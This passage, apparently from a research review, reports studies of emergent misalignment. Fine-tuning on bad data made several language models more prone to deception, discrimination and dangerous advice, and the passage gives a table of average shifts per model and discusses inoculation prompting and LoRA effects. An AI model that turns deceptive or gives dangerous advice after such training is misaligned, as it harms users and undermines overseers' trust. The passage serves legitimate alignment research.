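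Hermes-3 is a further-trained version of a Llama-3.1-8B model, so a difference in architecture can't explain why its rate fell much more than Llama's. Its earlier training and its higher starting rate (85%, compared with 70%) are more likely reasons. However, Nawal and colleagues ran the recipe only once per model, and adjusting it might have helped the models on which it failed.

The effect of inoculation prompting also varies between models. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the models' own answers, because reinforcement learning does the same and Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning. When the inoculation prompt was present, misalignment in GPT-4.1 was 11.6% after this training, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

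Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each kind they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. The average shifts for the models trained on bad data were:

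| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The shift had no clear relationship with model size. Some of Ministral's shift may come from a loss of ability, because its scores on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. The results also depended on the dataset. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight original questions, although it increased discrimination on the larger test.

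Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted emergent misalignment because fine-tuning on the bad data had less effect on it, rather than because of its hybrid architecture, which uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. In the 48 layers without full attention, these additions did not reach the recurrent parts that combine information from different tokens. If this weakened the fine-tuning, the same settings might also be less effective at teaching the model good behaviour.
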